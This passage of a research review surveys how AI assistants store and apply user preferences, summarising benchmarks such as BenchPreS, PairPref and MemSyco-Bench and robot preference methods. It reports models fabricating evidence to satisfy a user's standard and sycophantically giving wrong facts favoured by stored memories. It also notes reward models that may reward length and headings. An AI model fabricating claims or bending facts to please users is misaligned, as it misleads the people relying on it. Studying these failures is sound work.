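Most of these tests use invented people. For *ProcessPrefBench*, Yang and Liu (2026) instead collected three months of real conversations between two knowledge workers and their AI assistants. They looked for standards the users applied to the assistants' work, such as how much evidence an answer needs or how to organise an analysis. For example, one user objected to a product analysis that focused on market share, and asked who used the product and how. Six weeks later, the user asked about a different product without repeating this request.

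Each user identified standards of this kind in their own conversations, along with later tasks where those standards should apply, which produced 66 cases. Three models then answered each later request with no information about the user, with the whole earlier conversation, or with a short statement of the standard that the model itself had written from that conversation. An answer scored 0 if it ignored the standard, 1 if it followed it superficially, and 2 if the standard changed the reasoning, organisation, conclusion or delivery.

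| What the model receives | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen-Max | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new request | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| The earlier conversation | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| A distilled standard, to apply always | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| A distilled standard, to apply if relevant | 1.11 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

On average, the earlier conversation raised the score by 0.20 points and the distilled standard by 0.24, a difference well within the margin of error. This is close to the test missing from the CLIPR experiments, because the same model used the same conversation first as a transcript and then in distilled form. Distilling might matter more for an assistant with months of conversations, since Yang and Liu gave the model only the relevant one.

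Even when given the right conversation, the models averaged less than 1 out of 2. The last row shows one reason. The users had confirmed that the standard should apply in all 66 cases, so an instruction to apply it only if relevant should have made no difference. Instead, it lowered every model's score and eliminated Qwen-Max's gain. The models apparently misjudged the scope of the standard, as the argument predicts when that scope isn't recorded.

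It is unclear whether anyone could have recorded the scope of this preference. The user who objected to the market-share analysis was thinking about one product, and probably couldn't have listed all the future questions to which the objection would apply. They would have left a field for scope empty or filled it with a guess.

Giving the model either the conversation or the distilled standard also raised the share of answers flagged for fabricated evidence, such as unsupported claims about papers or data, from 5.8% to about 10%. In Yang and Liu's examples, the user's standard called for specific evidence that wasn't in the materials, and the model made it up. Other flagged details may have come from the earlier conversation, which the model that checked the answers couldn't see.

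These results come from only two people, one of whom is an author of the paper, and one person accounts for 52 of the 66 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the scoring and was stricter than the two people who checked a sample of its scores. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

### What a fair comparison would need

Models that use text unreliably may not do better with structured records. A language model usually has to fill in the record from a conversation, and it can misread the user just as easily as when it writes a sentence. If it misses that Ruth was talking about meals, it will leave the scope blank or enter "always". Some failures also happen after the system has understood the preference, as with the robots in LIBERO-PeRM that couldn't carry out clearly stated preferences in a new layout.

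Existing comparisons with structured systems don't favour structure, but they aren't fair tests of it. In Feng and colleagues' study, Zep stored the conversations as a graph of linked facts. It could recall only 52.9% of the preferences users had stated outright, whereas ordinary text search over the conversations made about 98% available. Zep lost much of the information before its structure could help. LangMem and PREFINE likewise differ in how they collect and check information as well as in how they store it.

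A fair test would store the same preferences in three ways. For Ruth, the first version would be the bare note, "Prefers fruit to crisps". The second would be a sentence saying that she prefers fruit for her own snacks because she wants to eat better, and would pay a little more for it, but puts her weekly budget first. The third would split the second version's information into separate fields for reason, scope, strength and priority. Each version would go directly into the same model's prompt, with the same new tasks, including some where the preference shouldn't apply.

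If the full sentence worked better than the bare note, the extra information would explain the difference. The argument for structure holds only if the record also works better than the full sentence, since those two differ only in form. If they worked equally well, developers could get the same benefit by telling assistants what to include in their notes. The test would also have to be repeated with many preferences at once, because a program can sort records by their fields before the model sees them, which it can't reliably do with sentences.

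## Preferences applied where they do not belong

An assistant that carries preferences into new tasks will sometimes carry one too far. Over-application is the use of a stored preference in a situation where it does not hold or is out of place. Ruth's lunch for guests could go wrong in four ways:

- The circumstances are wrong. Ruth likes cold drinks with meals, so the assistant serves iced tea, although the lunch is in the garden in November.
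- The audience is wrong. The assistant buys no crisps and offers nobody coffee at half past two, because of Ruth's own diet and caffeine limit.
- The preference distorts a fact. Ruth asks which of two desserts has less sugar. The assistant names the fruit salad because she prefers fruit, although the syrup makes it the sweeter one.
- The preference has lapsed. Ruth gave up her diet last month, but the assistant still plans the menu around it.

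A lapsed preference causes errors because the record is out of date, which corrections are meant to fix. In the other three cases, the note can be accurate and on the right topic, so neither a correction nor a better search would remove the error. The assistant has to recognise that a true statement about Ruth shouldn't decide this answer.

### Writing to other people

Audience matters most obviously when an assistant writes to someone on the user's behalf. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on such messages. Each of its ten invented users has a memory of about 152 plain statements, including five preferences about how the assistant writes: a role, a format, a tone, a habit such as using emojis, and a nickname. The model writes to 39 recipients, including a bank's loan officer and a tax officer, for whom bold type may be suitable but jokes are not.

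Three of the researchers independently decided which preferences suited each message, and the benchmark includes only cases on which all three agreed. On average, 1.7 of the five preferences were suitable and 3.3 were not. A separate model then judged which preferences each message had followed. The misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences that the model followed, and the appropriate application rate is the share of suitable ones:

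$$\text{MR} = \frac{\text{unsuitable preferences followed}}{\text{all unsuitable preferences}}, \qquad \text{AAR} = \frac{\text{suitable preferences followed}}{\text{all suitable preferences}}.$$

A model that follows every preference scores 100% on both rates, and one that ignores them all scores 0%. Only the gap between them shows whether a model can tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones. The table shows results for the four largest models, first with an ordinary memory prompt and then with an added instruction to use suitable preferences and leave out the rest.

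| Model | MR | AAR | MR with instruction | AAR with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

Without the instruction, Gemini 3 Pro followed nearly three unsuitable preferences per message. One model explained a tenant's rental history in the voice of a comedian, and another signed a message to an insurance agent "Rambo". The models had the most trouble leaving out emojis and nicknames. All ten models could list the user's preferences when asked, so forgetting did not cause these errors.

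Yoon and colleagues conclude that models that follow preferences more faithfully also over-apply them more, but their scores support this only weakly. The correlation between the two rates is about 0.5 across the ten models, and it drops to about 0.1 without Mistral 7B, a small model that followed few preferences of either kind. The four models in the table have almost the same AAR, while their misapplication rates range from 41% to 86%.

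Comparisons within model families give stronger evidence. The versions of Qwen3 and K-EXAONE that used step-by-step reasoning followed more suitable preferences than the versions without it, but also more unsuitable ones. Reasoning seems to have made the models follow whatever was in their memory more thoroughly. But with the added instruction, the reasoning version of Qwen3 followed more suitable preferences and fewer unsuitable ones than the other version, so reasoning could also help it leave out unsuitable preferences.

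### One preference, two situations

BenchPreS covers formal messages, where the conventions are clear. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests everyday advice, where the assistant has to infer from the circumstances that a preference shouldn't apply. The benchmark has 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same user request and the same stored preference, which is still true in both but should guide the answer in only one.

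In one pair of situations, a user who finds food worth ordering only if it is painfully spicy asks what to order at a noodle restaurant. In the first, the user is eating alone. In the second, the user is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The user doesn't ask for something milder. Other pairs change the time available, the user's health or mood, the budget, or who the choice is for.

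The researchers tested each model in two ways. In the first, the model chose from four replies: one that followed the preference, two that set it aside (one mentioning it, one not), and one about something else. In the second, the model wrote its own answer. A pair of situations counted as a success only if the model handled both correctly. Choosing replies at random would succeed on one pair in eight.

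| Model | Chose correctly in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers | Wrote a suitable answer in both situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Models often chose the right replies to both prompts in a pair, then used the preference in both of their own answers. Claude Opus 5 did this in 89% of the pairs where it had chosen correctly. In one such pair, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market. When the user had credit only for the self-service urn, Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that recommended ordinary drip coffee. But in its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn, spend the credit on food, and walk to another shop for coffee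 later.

Lu and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap. When a model chooses from a list of replies, one of them already sets the preference aside, but when it writes freely, it has to think of such a reply itself. It may also treat a preference on the right topic as one that applies. Or it may start by trying to satisfy the preference and use its reasoning to get around any obstacles, as in the coffee answer. They propose experiments to separate these explanations but have not run them. In one, the model would draft an answer with the preference and another without it, then choose between them.

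Relevance was a poor guide to whether a preference should be applied. A classifier that read the preference, the request and the situation marked the preference as relevant in both situations for 98.6% of pairs. When asked separately whether to apply the preference, it chose to do so in 87.9% of the situations that called for it and 25.2% of those that did not. A plain sentence stating the preference and a description of the situation were therefore usually enough for the system to decide correctly when it had to decide explicitly.

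The figures for written answers are less certain than those for choices. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged the written answers, and no person checked its judgements. It counted implicit reliance on a preference as use, so a fairly mild Sichuan dish might still count as following a taste for spicy food. But it seldom found the preference in answers that models wrote without the memory, so it wasn't finding preferences indiscriminately. The researchers also excluded pairs in which an answer offered options for both situations, such as one dish for eating alone and another for company, though a user might find such an answer good.

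Some of the situations may be debatable too. After the researchers had revised 107 of 200 pairs, two people checked all 200. In 17.5% of the pairs, at least one of them did not reject the reply that followed the preference, even though the preference was supposed to be out of place there.

### Facts and scope

A stored statement about a user can also change an answer that should be the same for everybody. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. In ordinary sycophancy the user states an opinion in the current conversation, whereas here the opinion comes from memory and the user may not have mentioned it for months.

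To test factual judgement, the researchers placed familiar but misleading memories in earlier conversations and then asked a neutral question. For example, a user's fondness for a city should not affect the answer to a question about which city is the capital. Some of the memories are beliefs rather than preferences, such as a user's recollection from school that the Great Wall is visible from space.

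Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of the questions correctly and gave the answer favoured by the memory 18.7% of the time. With any of seven memory systems, accuracy fell to between 56% and 63%, and answers that followed the memory rose to between 32% and 43%. Giving the model the full conversation instead had a similar effect, with 61.7% of answers correct and 32.7% following the memory, so condensing conversations into notes did not cause the problem.

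Scope questions test whether the assistant applies a preference outside the setting it came from, for example by omitting required details from a team report because the user likes concise writing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 79% correctly with the full conversation and 83% with A-Mem's linked notes, but only 28% with Mem0 and 33% with LightMem, which both extract short notes. The share of answers that wrongly followed the preference rose only from 17% with the full conversation to 21% with Mem0 and 20% with LightMem, so most of the additional errors must have had another cause. The notes probably left out details that the model needed to answer at all.

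DeepSeek-V4-Flash also relied on outdated preferences more often when it worked from short notes, in 41% of cases with Mem0 and 49% with LightMem, compared with 16% with the full conversation.

### Missing scope or too much obedience

Going by the argument against text, preferences may be over-applied partly because a bare sentence such as "prefers a humorous tone" has no stated scope. But a model might be able to infer the scope and still follow the preference outside it, because it learned in training to act on whatever the prompt contains about the user.

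Changing the instruction but not the stored sentences helps to separate these explanations. An instruction to be selective can't supply information that the model needs and the sentences lack. In BenchPreS, such an instruction cut Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication rate from 86.5% to 12.8%, while its use of suitable preferences fell by less than four points. Gemini could evidently infer that jokes don't belong in a message to a loan officer. Missing scope therefore explains only a small part of its errors on messages like these. DeepSeek V3.2, however, still followed 40.7% of the unsuitable preferences with the same instruction.

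Instructions worked less well in PairPref. When the prompt explained that a preference can be true but not apply, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both written answers 54.0% of the time, down from 71.0%. Its share of pairs with two suitable answers rose from 17.9% to 26.8%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro became slightly worse on both measures. Perhaps the instruction helps only when a model already notices the conflict, and hiccups are a less obvious sign of conflict than the name of a tax office.

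Stating when a preference applies might help with some of these subtler cases. A note that the user likes very spicy food when eating alone would settle what to order for a shared bowl. But few people explaining how they like their coffee would think to add what they want when they can't afford it.

Warnings about memory can also make a model too cautious. In MemSyco-Bench, telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate raised its accuracy by 31.6 points when the full conversation contained a preference that conflicted with evidence. The same instruction lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks that called for a personalised answer. Yang and Liu saw a similar effect when they told models to apply a user's standard only if it was relevant. Asking the model "Are you sure?" was worse still and generally lowered accuracy.

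### What training may reward

Yoon and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for following preferences but seldom for leaving them out, though they did not test this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides indirect evidence by comparing users' judgements with those of automatic evaluators, including the kind of reward models developers use in training.

The study's 87 participants used questions and memories from their own ChatGPT accounts and added recent events from their lives. For each question, the same model wrote one answer with nine retrieved memories and another without any. Participants then said which answer they would rather receive, without knowing that personalisation was supposed to be better.

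With an ordinary prompt to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. With a prompt encouraging the model to personalise wherever possible, they preferred the answer without memories by 49.3% to 34.6%. With a cautious prompt, they slightly preferred the answer with memories, by 43.3% to 40.6%. Under the ordinary prompt, participants preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memories but Gemini 3.1 Pro's without them. The researchers had chosen questions where memories changed the answer most, so these percentages don't describe everyday use.

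Among the 291 comparisons with a strong preference, participants chose the answer with memories 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, as a judge, chose it 67.2% of the time, and Skywork, an existing reward model, 81.1%. A developer who trained an assistant to score well with such evaluators would probably teach it to use memories more than people want. These results support the explanation that assistants learn to over-apply preferences in training, but don't show that this happened to any commercial assistant.

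The researchers then built a reward model from the participants' choices. A language model compares the two answers on 12 features, including their length, the relevance of the memories, and how much each answer assumes about the user. The reward model combines the differences $x_j$ into the probability that the user prefers the answer with memories:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j x_j\Big),$$

where $w_j$ is the learned weight of feature $j$, $b$ is a constant, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. It predicted the choices of people it hadn't learned from with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 and 55.0% for always choosing the answer without memories. That is close to the consistency of the participants themselves. When ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later, they confirmed 73.9% of their strong preferences.

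Judging by the weights, such training could also reward length and headings. An increase of one standard deviation in the relevance of the memories multiplies the odds that the user prefers the answer with memories by about 1.5, but the same increase in relative length multiplies them by 1.8, and in the number of headings by 1.9. Unjustified assumptions about the user lower the odds by about a fifth. The researchers have not yet trained an assistant on this reward. An assistant trained on it might learn to judge its memories better, or just to write longer answers with more headings.

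### Sorting memories under headings

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tested the effect of a memory's form more directly. They gave seven models the same memories in the same words, either as a flat list or sorted under headings. One sorted version had 11 fixed headings, such as health, finance, employment and personal. A flexible version let a language model add up to two more, and a third version divided each heading into subheadings.

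The cases come from PersistBench, a benchmark with up to 16 memories per question. 200 cases test for what the researchers call leakage, where memories from one part of the user's life wrongly affect an answer about another. Another 100 cases have a memory that the model should use. The table gives average failure rates for both, so lower is better.

| What the model receives | Leakage | Failure to use a helpful memory |
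|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Fixed headings | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Flexible headings | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Only memories very similar to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |
| Flat list, with an instruction to ignore memories unless clearly needed | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Flexible headings, with the same instruction | 25.4% | 30.7% |

Flexible headings reduced leakage in all seven models, by 8.8 points on average, without making them miss more of the helpful memories. The memories and models stayed the same, so the presentation must have caused the difference, which makes this better evidence for structure than the comparisons between whole memory systems. Subheadings reduced leakage by only 4.2 points, so more structure didn't help further.

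Instructing models to ignore unnecessary memories reduced leakage by about 28 points, more than three times as much as flexible headings did, but it also made them miss more helpful memories. Headings barely reduced sycophancy, because labelling a mistaken belief as personal or political doesn't make it less likely to sway the model. In another 200 cases, where a stored belief could bias the answer, models failed 96.5% of the time with the flat list and about 95% with headings.

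The main comparison had no version with random headings, so part of the improvement may come from breaking up the list rather than from what the headings mean. The headings also add very little structure. The sentences beneath them don't change, and no field records scope, strength or priority. In this test the model still read every memory, although a program could have hidden whole groups of them.

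Headings like these may stop Ruth's health notes from affecting a work email. They would help much less with her lunch for guests, because the menu and her own liking for fruit would both belong under food.

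## Structured representations, what they allow and what they lose

If each preference were stored with the person it concerns, a program could leave Ruth's liking for fruit out of the model's prompt when the model plans a menu for her guests. Researchers have built several kinds of record with parts like this, and each kind allows a different calculation.

### Slots for the device and the situation

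*TRAIL* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) describes a smart-home controller, Trail, that stores a preference in four slots and runs entirely inside the home. It uses a decision model, a language model that scores a list of options instead of writing text. To carry out "dim the living room light to 40%", Trail has the model choose a room, then a device in that room, then something the device can do. It multiplies the probabilities of these choices and refuses the request if the result is below 0.27. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.50, so the light dims, but three probabilities of 0.6 give 0.22, so Trail refuses the request.

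A user who says "I like the bedroom light at 40% when I'm reading" creates this entry:

| Device | Operation | Situation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom light | Set brightness | Reading | 40 |

Later, the user asks for the bedroom light at its usual brightness and mentions that they are reading. Trail identifies the device and the operation but finds no brightness value in the request, so it looks for a matching entry whose situation appears in the message and fills in 40%. If the user had asked for 60%, Trail would have used that and ignored the entry. Trail uses a fixed rule to decide whether a preference applies, whereas the models in BenchPreS had to use their own judgement.

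The researchers tested this memory in 100 simulated homes, each with one long conversation. They inserted 2,895 turns that tested memory among the ordinary requests. These turns involved preferences, device nicknames, corrections, and follow-ups such as "turn it off". An answer counted as correct only if every device command was exactly right.

| System | Turns that test memory | Ordinary requests |
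|---|---|---|
| Trail without memory | 27.7% | 87.2% |
| Trail with memory | 75.6% | 87.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B | 35.0% | 90.5% |
| The same, with the whole conversation in its prompt | 42.5% | 89.8% |

The whole conversation contained everything Trail had stored, but it raised the other model's score by less than eight points. It also slowed that model's typical response by about a quarter of a second, compared with 0.04 seconds for Trail's memory.

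The test suits Trail, however, because the researchers built the memory turns from templates for the same kinds of information that Trail stores. The score also combines preferences with nicknames and follow-ups, so it doesn't measure how well Trail handled preferences alone. The competing model is small and was fine-tuned on separate requests rather than conversations with a median length of 182 turns. A larger model might use the transcript much better.

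The slots guarantee that a command is valid, but not that it is what the user wants. When a user asked for "a bit warmer" in a room at 21°C, Trail set the thermostat to 26°C instead of the expected 22°C. Trail's entries also have to concern a device. Ruth's two o'clock limit on caffeine would need a slot for the time of day, and "fruit rather than crisps, because I want to eat better" doesn't fit the form at all.

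### Weights for preferences that conflict

A situation slot shows when a preference holds, but not what to do when two preferences hold and conflict. Suppose Ruth has a late lunch at three o'clock and wants a drink with it. She likes cold drinks with meals and avoids caffeine after two, but the kitchen has only iced coffee and hot herbal tea. A system with weighted attributes gives each attribute a number and adds up the numbers for each option:

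$$U(a) = \sum_i w_i\,x_i(a),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$, and $x_i(a)$ is 1 if option $a$ has that attribute in the current situation and 0 otherwise. In this invented case, a cold drink with a meal counts $+2$ and caffeine after two o'clock counts $-5$.

| Option at three o'clock | Cold with a meal | Caffeine after two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced coffee | +2 | −5 | −3 |
| Hot herbal tea | 0 | 0 | 0 |

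The tea has the higher score. At one o'clock the iced coffee would score $+2$ and be chosen instead, because the caffeine attribute applies only after two. The sentences "Likes cold drinks with meals" and "No caffeine after two" express the same two preferences, but not which takes priority when they conflict.

The size of the difference is useful too. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a difference of 3 means that Ruth would choose the tea about 95% of the time. If caffeine counted only $-2.5$, the difference would be 0.5 and she would choose the tea about 62% of the time, so the assistant might check with her.

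The assistant can also calculate whether to ask Ruth first. Suppose it assigns equal probability to caffeine weights of $-1$ and $-5$. The iced coffee then scores either $+1$ or $-3$, with an average of $-1$, so if the assistant doesn't ask, it should bring the tea, which scores 0. If it asks, it can bring the coffee in the half of cases where the coffee scores $+1$ and the tea in the rest, for an average of 0.5. Asking is worthwhile if interrupting Ruth subtracts less than 0.5 from the score.

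One more sentence could also resolve this conflict: "Ruth would rather have a hot drink than caffeine after two." But ten preferences make 45 pairs, and each pair could need its own sentence. Even then, the sentences wouldn't show whether two minor preferences together outweigh a major one, whereas ten weights, one for each preference, would cover every combination.

The weights are hard to find. Ruth knows that caffeine keeps her awake, but not that its weight is $-5$. A system has to estimate the weights, for example from ratings (CAPE) or from a push and a spoken correction (QuickLAP).

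### Features that a robot infers or edits

A weighted sum can include only the features on its list, so robotics researchers have looked for ways to build the list from what users do and say. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) starts from differences in a user's behaviour. The robot plans with a state abstraction, a reduced description of the scene that keeps only what matters for the task. A language model can usually infer from the instruction what matters, but an instruction to throw away a can doesn't mention what the user wants the robot to avoid on the way.

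In one example, the user steers the robot directly to the bin when a shirt is on the floor, but steers it around a drill. The system detects that the two paths differ although the instruction doesn't explain why. It prompts GPT-4 to list the hidden preferences that could explain the difference and estimate how probable each is. It then uses the most probable one, such as "avoid electronics", to prompt GPT-4 for the objects the robot should attend to. A four-legged robot trained this way walked across a pair of trousers but went around a laptop, although a drill was the only electronic item in the demonstrations.

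In simulation, the method did significantly better than competing methods on four of nine tasks. These tasks involved common preferences, such as keeping food away from a hot stove. A language model can't predict someone's favourite food, so when its probabilities are too evenly spread, the system prompts the user for the answer. Twelve participants found describing a preference in words less demanding and less frustrating than picking the relevant features from a list. Robots that used their descriptions also succeeded more often than those that relied on GPT-4's predictions.

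The robot acts on a list of objects, but the link between the drill and the laptop comes from a sentence. If the record had contained only "avoid: drill", the robot would have had no reason to avoid the laptop.

Peng and colleagues' method builds its list once, but *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which keeps revising its list as the user corrects the robot. FLEX scores movements with a weighted sum of features. If the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", GPT-4o can add distance from the laptop as a feature, generalise this to distance from electronics, and remove features that don't matter, such as distance from a wooden bowl. FLEX then learns the weights from demonstrations.

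The researchers first tested the edits on a simple grid with simulated demonstrations. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst.

| Method | Needs a new feature | Needs a broader feature | Needs all three edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Only removes features from a full list | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o rewrites the list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

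The last row shows results for the same language model that FLEX used, but without separate steps for the three edits. The model could evidently make the edits, but it was much less reliable when it had to make them all at once.

With a simulated robot arm, the researchers made five corrections in a row, changing the objects between corrections. FLEX learned the preference after one or two corrections and kept it, whereas the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. In a user study, 12 participants rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intentions than the method that only adds features and the one that only removes them, but not significantly easier to use. As in the QuickLAP study, the researchers had told participants which preference to teach.

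FLEX generalises by common sense, and the paper acknowledges that this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If Ruth worries about her laptop only because it holds her photographs, the robot will also take detours around a pocket calculator. FLEX also ignores what a correction reveals about the strength of a preference, so "stay even further away" doesn't change any weight.

### Scales for how a robot moves

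Some preferences are hard to put on a list of features because they are matters of degree. A user may want the table wiped "a bit more firmly", and no one has labelled the robot's training data with that phrase. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, place a robot's ways of doing a task on a single scale. A neural network assigns each demonstration $\xi_i$ a number $z_i$, and training pushes these numbers towards

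$$|z_i - z_j| = \beta\, d(\xi_i, \xi_j),$$

where $d$ measures how much two demonstrations differ and $\beta$ is a constant. Equal steps on the scale then produce roughly equal changes in behaviour. Only the two ends need labels, such as "gentle" and "firm".

When the user asks for a change, GPT-4o mini receives the two labels and the current value and outputs a new value. Under its instructions, "slightly more" should move the value by 10% to 20% of the range, and "much more" by 30% to 40%. On a scale from 0 to 1, "a bit more firmly" would raise a robot's value from 0.4 to between 0.5 and 0.6.

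The researchers tested TacStyle on wiping in simulation and on folding a T-shirt with a real arm. The competing robots received the instruction directly as an input, without a scale. They performed about as well as TacStyle when every style in the training data had a label, but much worse when only the extremes did. In another test, the researchers told each robot five times to fold "a bit more loosely than before". TacStyle's folds became looser each time, whereas the competing robots soon settled on a fixed tightness. They settled on a similar tightness when asked for tighter folds.

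Robledo and colleagues acknowledge that a single scale can't represent "wipe firmly but slowly". A language model wrote the test instructions, and real users may be less clear about how much change they want.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people name as many scales as they like. A person watches two attempts at a task, writes down what they would judge them on, such as speed or carefulness, and says which attempt was better on each scale. They don't have to pick an overall winner when there is no sensible choice. In a task of putting toast on a plate, for example, one attempt might use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast.

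A single reward model learns from all these judgements. It takes a movement and a label, and scores the movement only on the quality the label names. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model again links the scores to people's choices. Because the label is ordinary text, the reward model can treat "fast" and "speed" as related. The robot then trains on each movement together with its separate scores, so a user can later ask for high speed, high carefulness or both.

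For the toast task alone, people compared 295 pairs of attempts and used 41 labels. On the four real tasks, the method beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points. The abstract reports this lead for all six tasks, including two in simulation. But in the simulated task scored by success rate, the method led by only five points (84% to 79%), within the margin of error.

Keeping the scores separate also let the robot combine behaviours. In a simulated task, the demonstrations showed it placing a nut on the left peg quickly or slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. The robot learned to place the nut on the right peg quickly, but a robot trained on overall preferences did not.

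Torne and colleagues argue that adding the scores into a single total would lose this ability and make errors in the reward easier to exploit during training. But someone still has to choose a fixed set of labels before the robot trains. If Ruth later cares about something else, such as noise, the robot has no scale for it.

A system can also turn a preference into code. *ROSETTA* converts free-form comments about a robot's behaviour into small programs that score it, and reports an 87% average success rate and 86% human satisfaction across 116 preferences. A program can combine conditions in ways that a fixed form can't, although few users could check it.

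### Links between facts

A graph stores what an assistant knows about a user as nodes joined by links. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveys such systems. Some nodes hold evidence, such as a sentence from a conversation. Others hold single facts or broader conclusions about the user. The links can show which evidence supports a fact, which event came first, or which facts belong together. Many systems also record when a fact was valid.

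A graph could link Ruth's wish to eat better to her liking for fruit and to her assistant's choice of plain oats. If she gives up her diet, a program can mark the wish as no longer valid and follow the links to everything that depended on it. With a list of sentences, a language model would have to reread every note and guess which ones came from the diet. The links also help if Ruth deletes a conversation, because a program can find the conclusions drawn from it. However, according to the survey, it is an open question how reliably existing systems then revise those conclusions.

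Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a new statement may conflict with an old one. The user may have changed, the record may have been wrong, or both statements may be true in different circumstances. They warn against always letting the newest statement replace the old one. That rule would work if Ruth switched from tea to coffee, but if she asked for hot cocoa in bed, it would erase the record that she likes cold drinks with meals.

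These benefits depend on the system creating the right links. If it stored Ruth's preference for fruit without linking it to her diet, marking the diet as over would leave that preference in place. The survey says more generally that adopting a graph isn't enough. Zep's graph, for instance, lost many of the preferences that users had stated outright.

### Text with evidence, scope and status

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps claims about the user as sentences but attaches three fields to each: the evidence for the claim, its scope and its status. The status shows whether the claim is active, a later preference has replaced it, or the user has withdrawn it. For example, a request for oat milk can have the scope "this delivery only", and a liking for spicy food can have the status "retracted (message 61)". The records have no field for strength or priority.

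A fine-tuned model with nine billion parameters reads the user's history and current request, then writes records relevant to the request. A larger model uses these records to answer or act. The system keeps the raw history and writes new records whenever the history or the request changes, so an error in one set of records doesn't carry over into the next.

Using HabitusMem, two larger models, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, correctly answered 53.7% and 48.4% of 5,000 multiple-choice questions that depended on a user's preferences. With the best competing memory for each, they scored 48.9% and 43.8%. A-MEM's linked notes did slightly better than a rewritten summary with Qwen but worse with DeepSeek, so links alone gave no consistent advantage. Both models scored highest with the full history, at about 57% and 52%. When the models wrote their own answers, however, a judge gave higher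 scores to those based on HabitusMem's records.

Lu and colleagues also trained a version that wrote plain bullet points without the three fields, using the same examples and settings. The fields raised accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by only 1.3 and 1.9 points. The next table compares the two versions on 771 ordering or booking tasks, with four attempts at each. The first number in each cell is for Qwen and the second is for DeepSeek.

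| Records | Average reward | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| With evidence, scope and status | 0.329 / 0.357 | 56.2% / 58.0% | 13.1% / 12.8% |
| Plain bullet points | 0.325 / 0.332 | 49.3% / 53.4% | 17.3% / 13.6% |

With the fields, the models completed more of the tasks at least once. With plain text, they completed more of them every time.

This is close to a fair test of structure, but the plain version removed information as well as form. It had no separate entries for evidence, scope or status, though the claim itself could still mention a limit. The test therefore compares something like a bare note with a full record. It doesn't include a sentence containing the same information as the record, which would show whether form matters. Still, the bare note did almost as well as the full record, so the record's form can't have added much in these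 tests.

Selecting the right content mattered far more. When the researchers withheld the current request from the model that writes the records, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 53.7% to about 40% and from 48.4% to about 34%.

### What a fixed form leaves out

Every structured record depends on someone deciding which parts a preference has. CAPE's questions cover only the attributes on its list, and few designers would have thought of 41 ways to judge how a robot serves toast. FLEX and ROSETTA can write code for new features, but only for those their language models detect in what the user says. Nguyen and colleagues similarly note that a graph designed for one field, such as health care, suits that field better but is less useful elsewhere.

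Filling in the form introduces errors of its own. If Ruth says at three o'clock, "No coffee this late, I slept terribly last night," an assistant might store "caffeine: avoid; after: 15:00". Her bad night suggests she meant only today, but the entry omits it. The 15:00 cutoff comes from the clock rather than from anything she said, and a program that reads the entry can't tell that the assistant guessed it. An evidence field lets someone check the entry, but only if the system keeps her original words.

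Additive weights also fail when one preference depends on another, as with the fast, silent robot that startles people. A designer can add a term for the combination. If Ruth likes either milk or lemon in her tea, each worth $+2$, but would pour away tea with both because the lemon curdles the milk, her utility could be

$$U = 2x_{\text{milk}} + 2x_{\text{lemon}} - 9\,x_{\text{milk}}\,x_{\text{lemon}}.$$

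Tea with both then scores $-5$ instead of $+4$. But 15 attributes have 105 possible pairs, and the system needs evidence about each pair that matters. It would also need terms for combinations of three or more attributes if those mattered.

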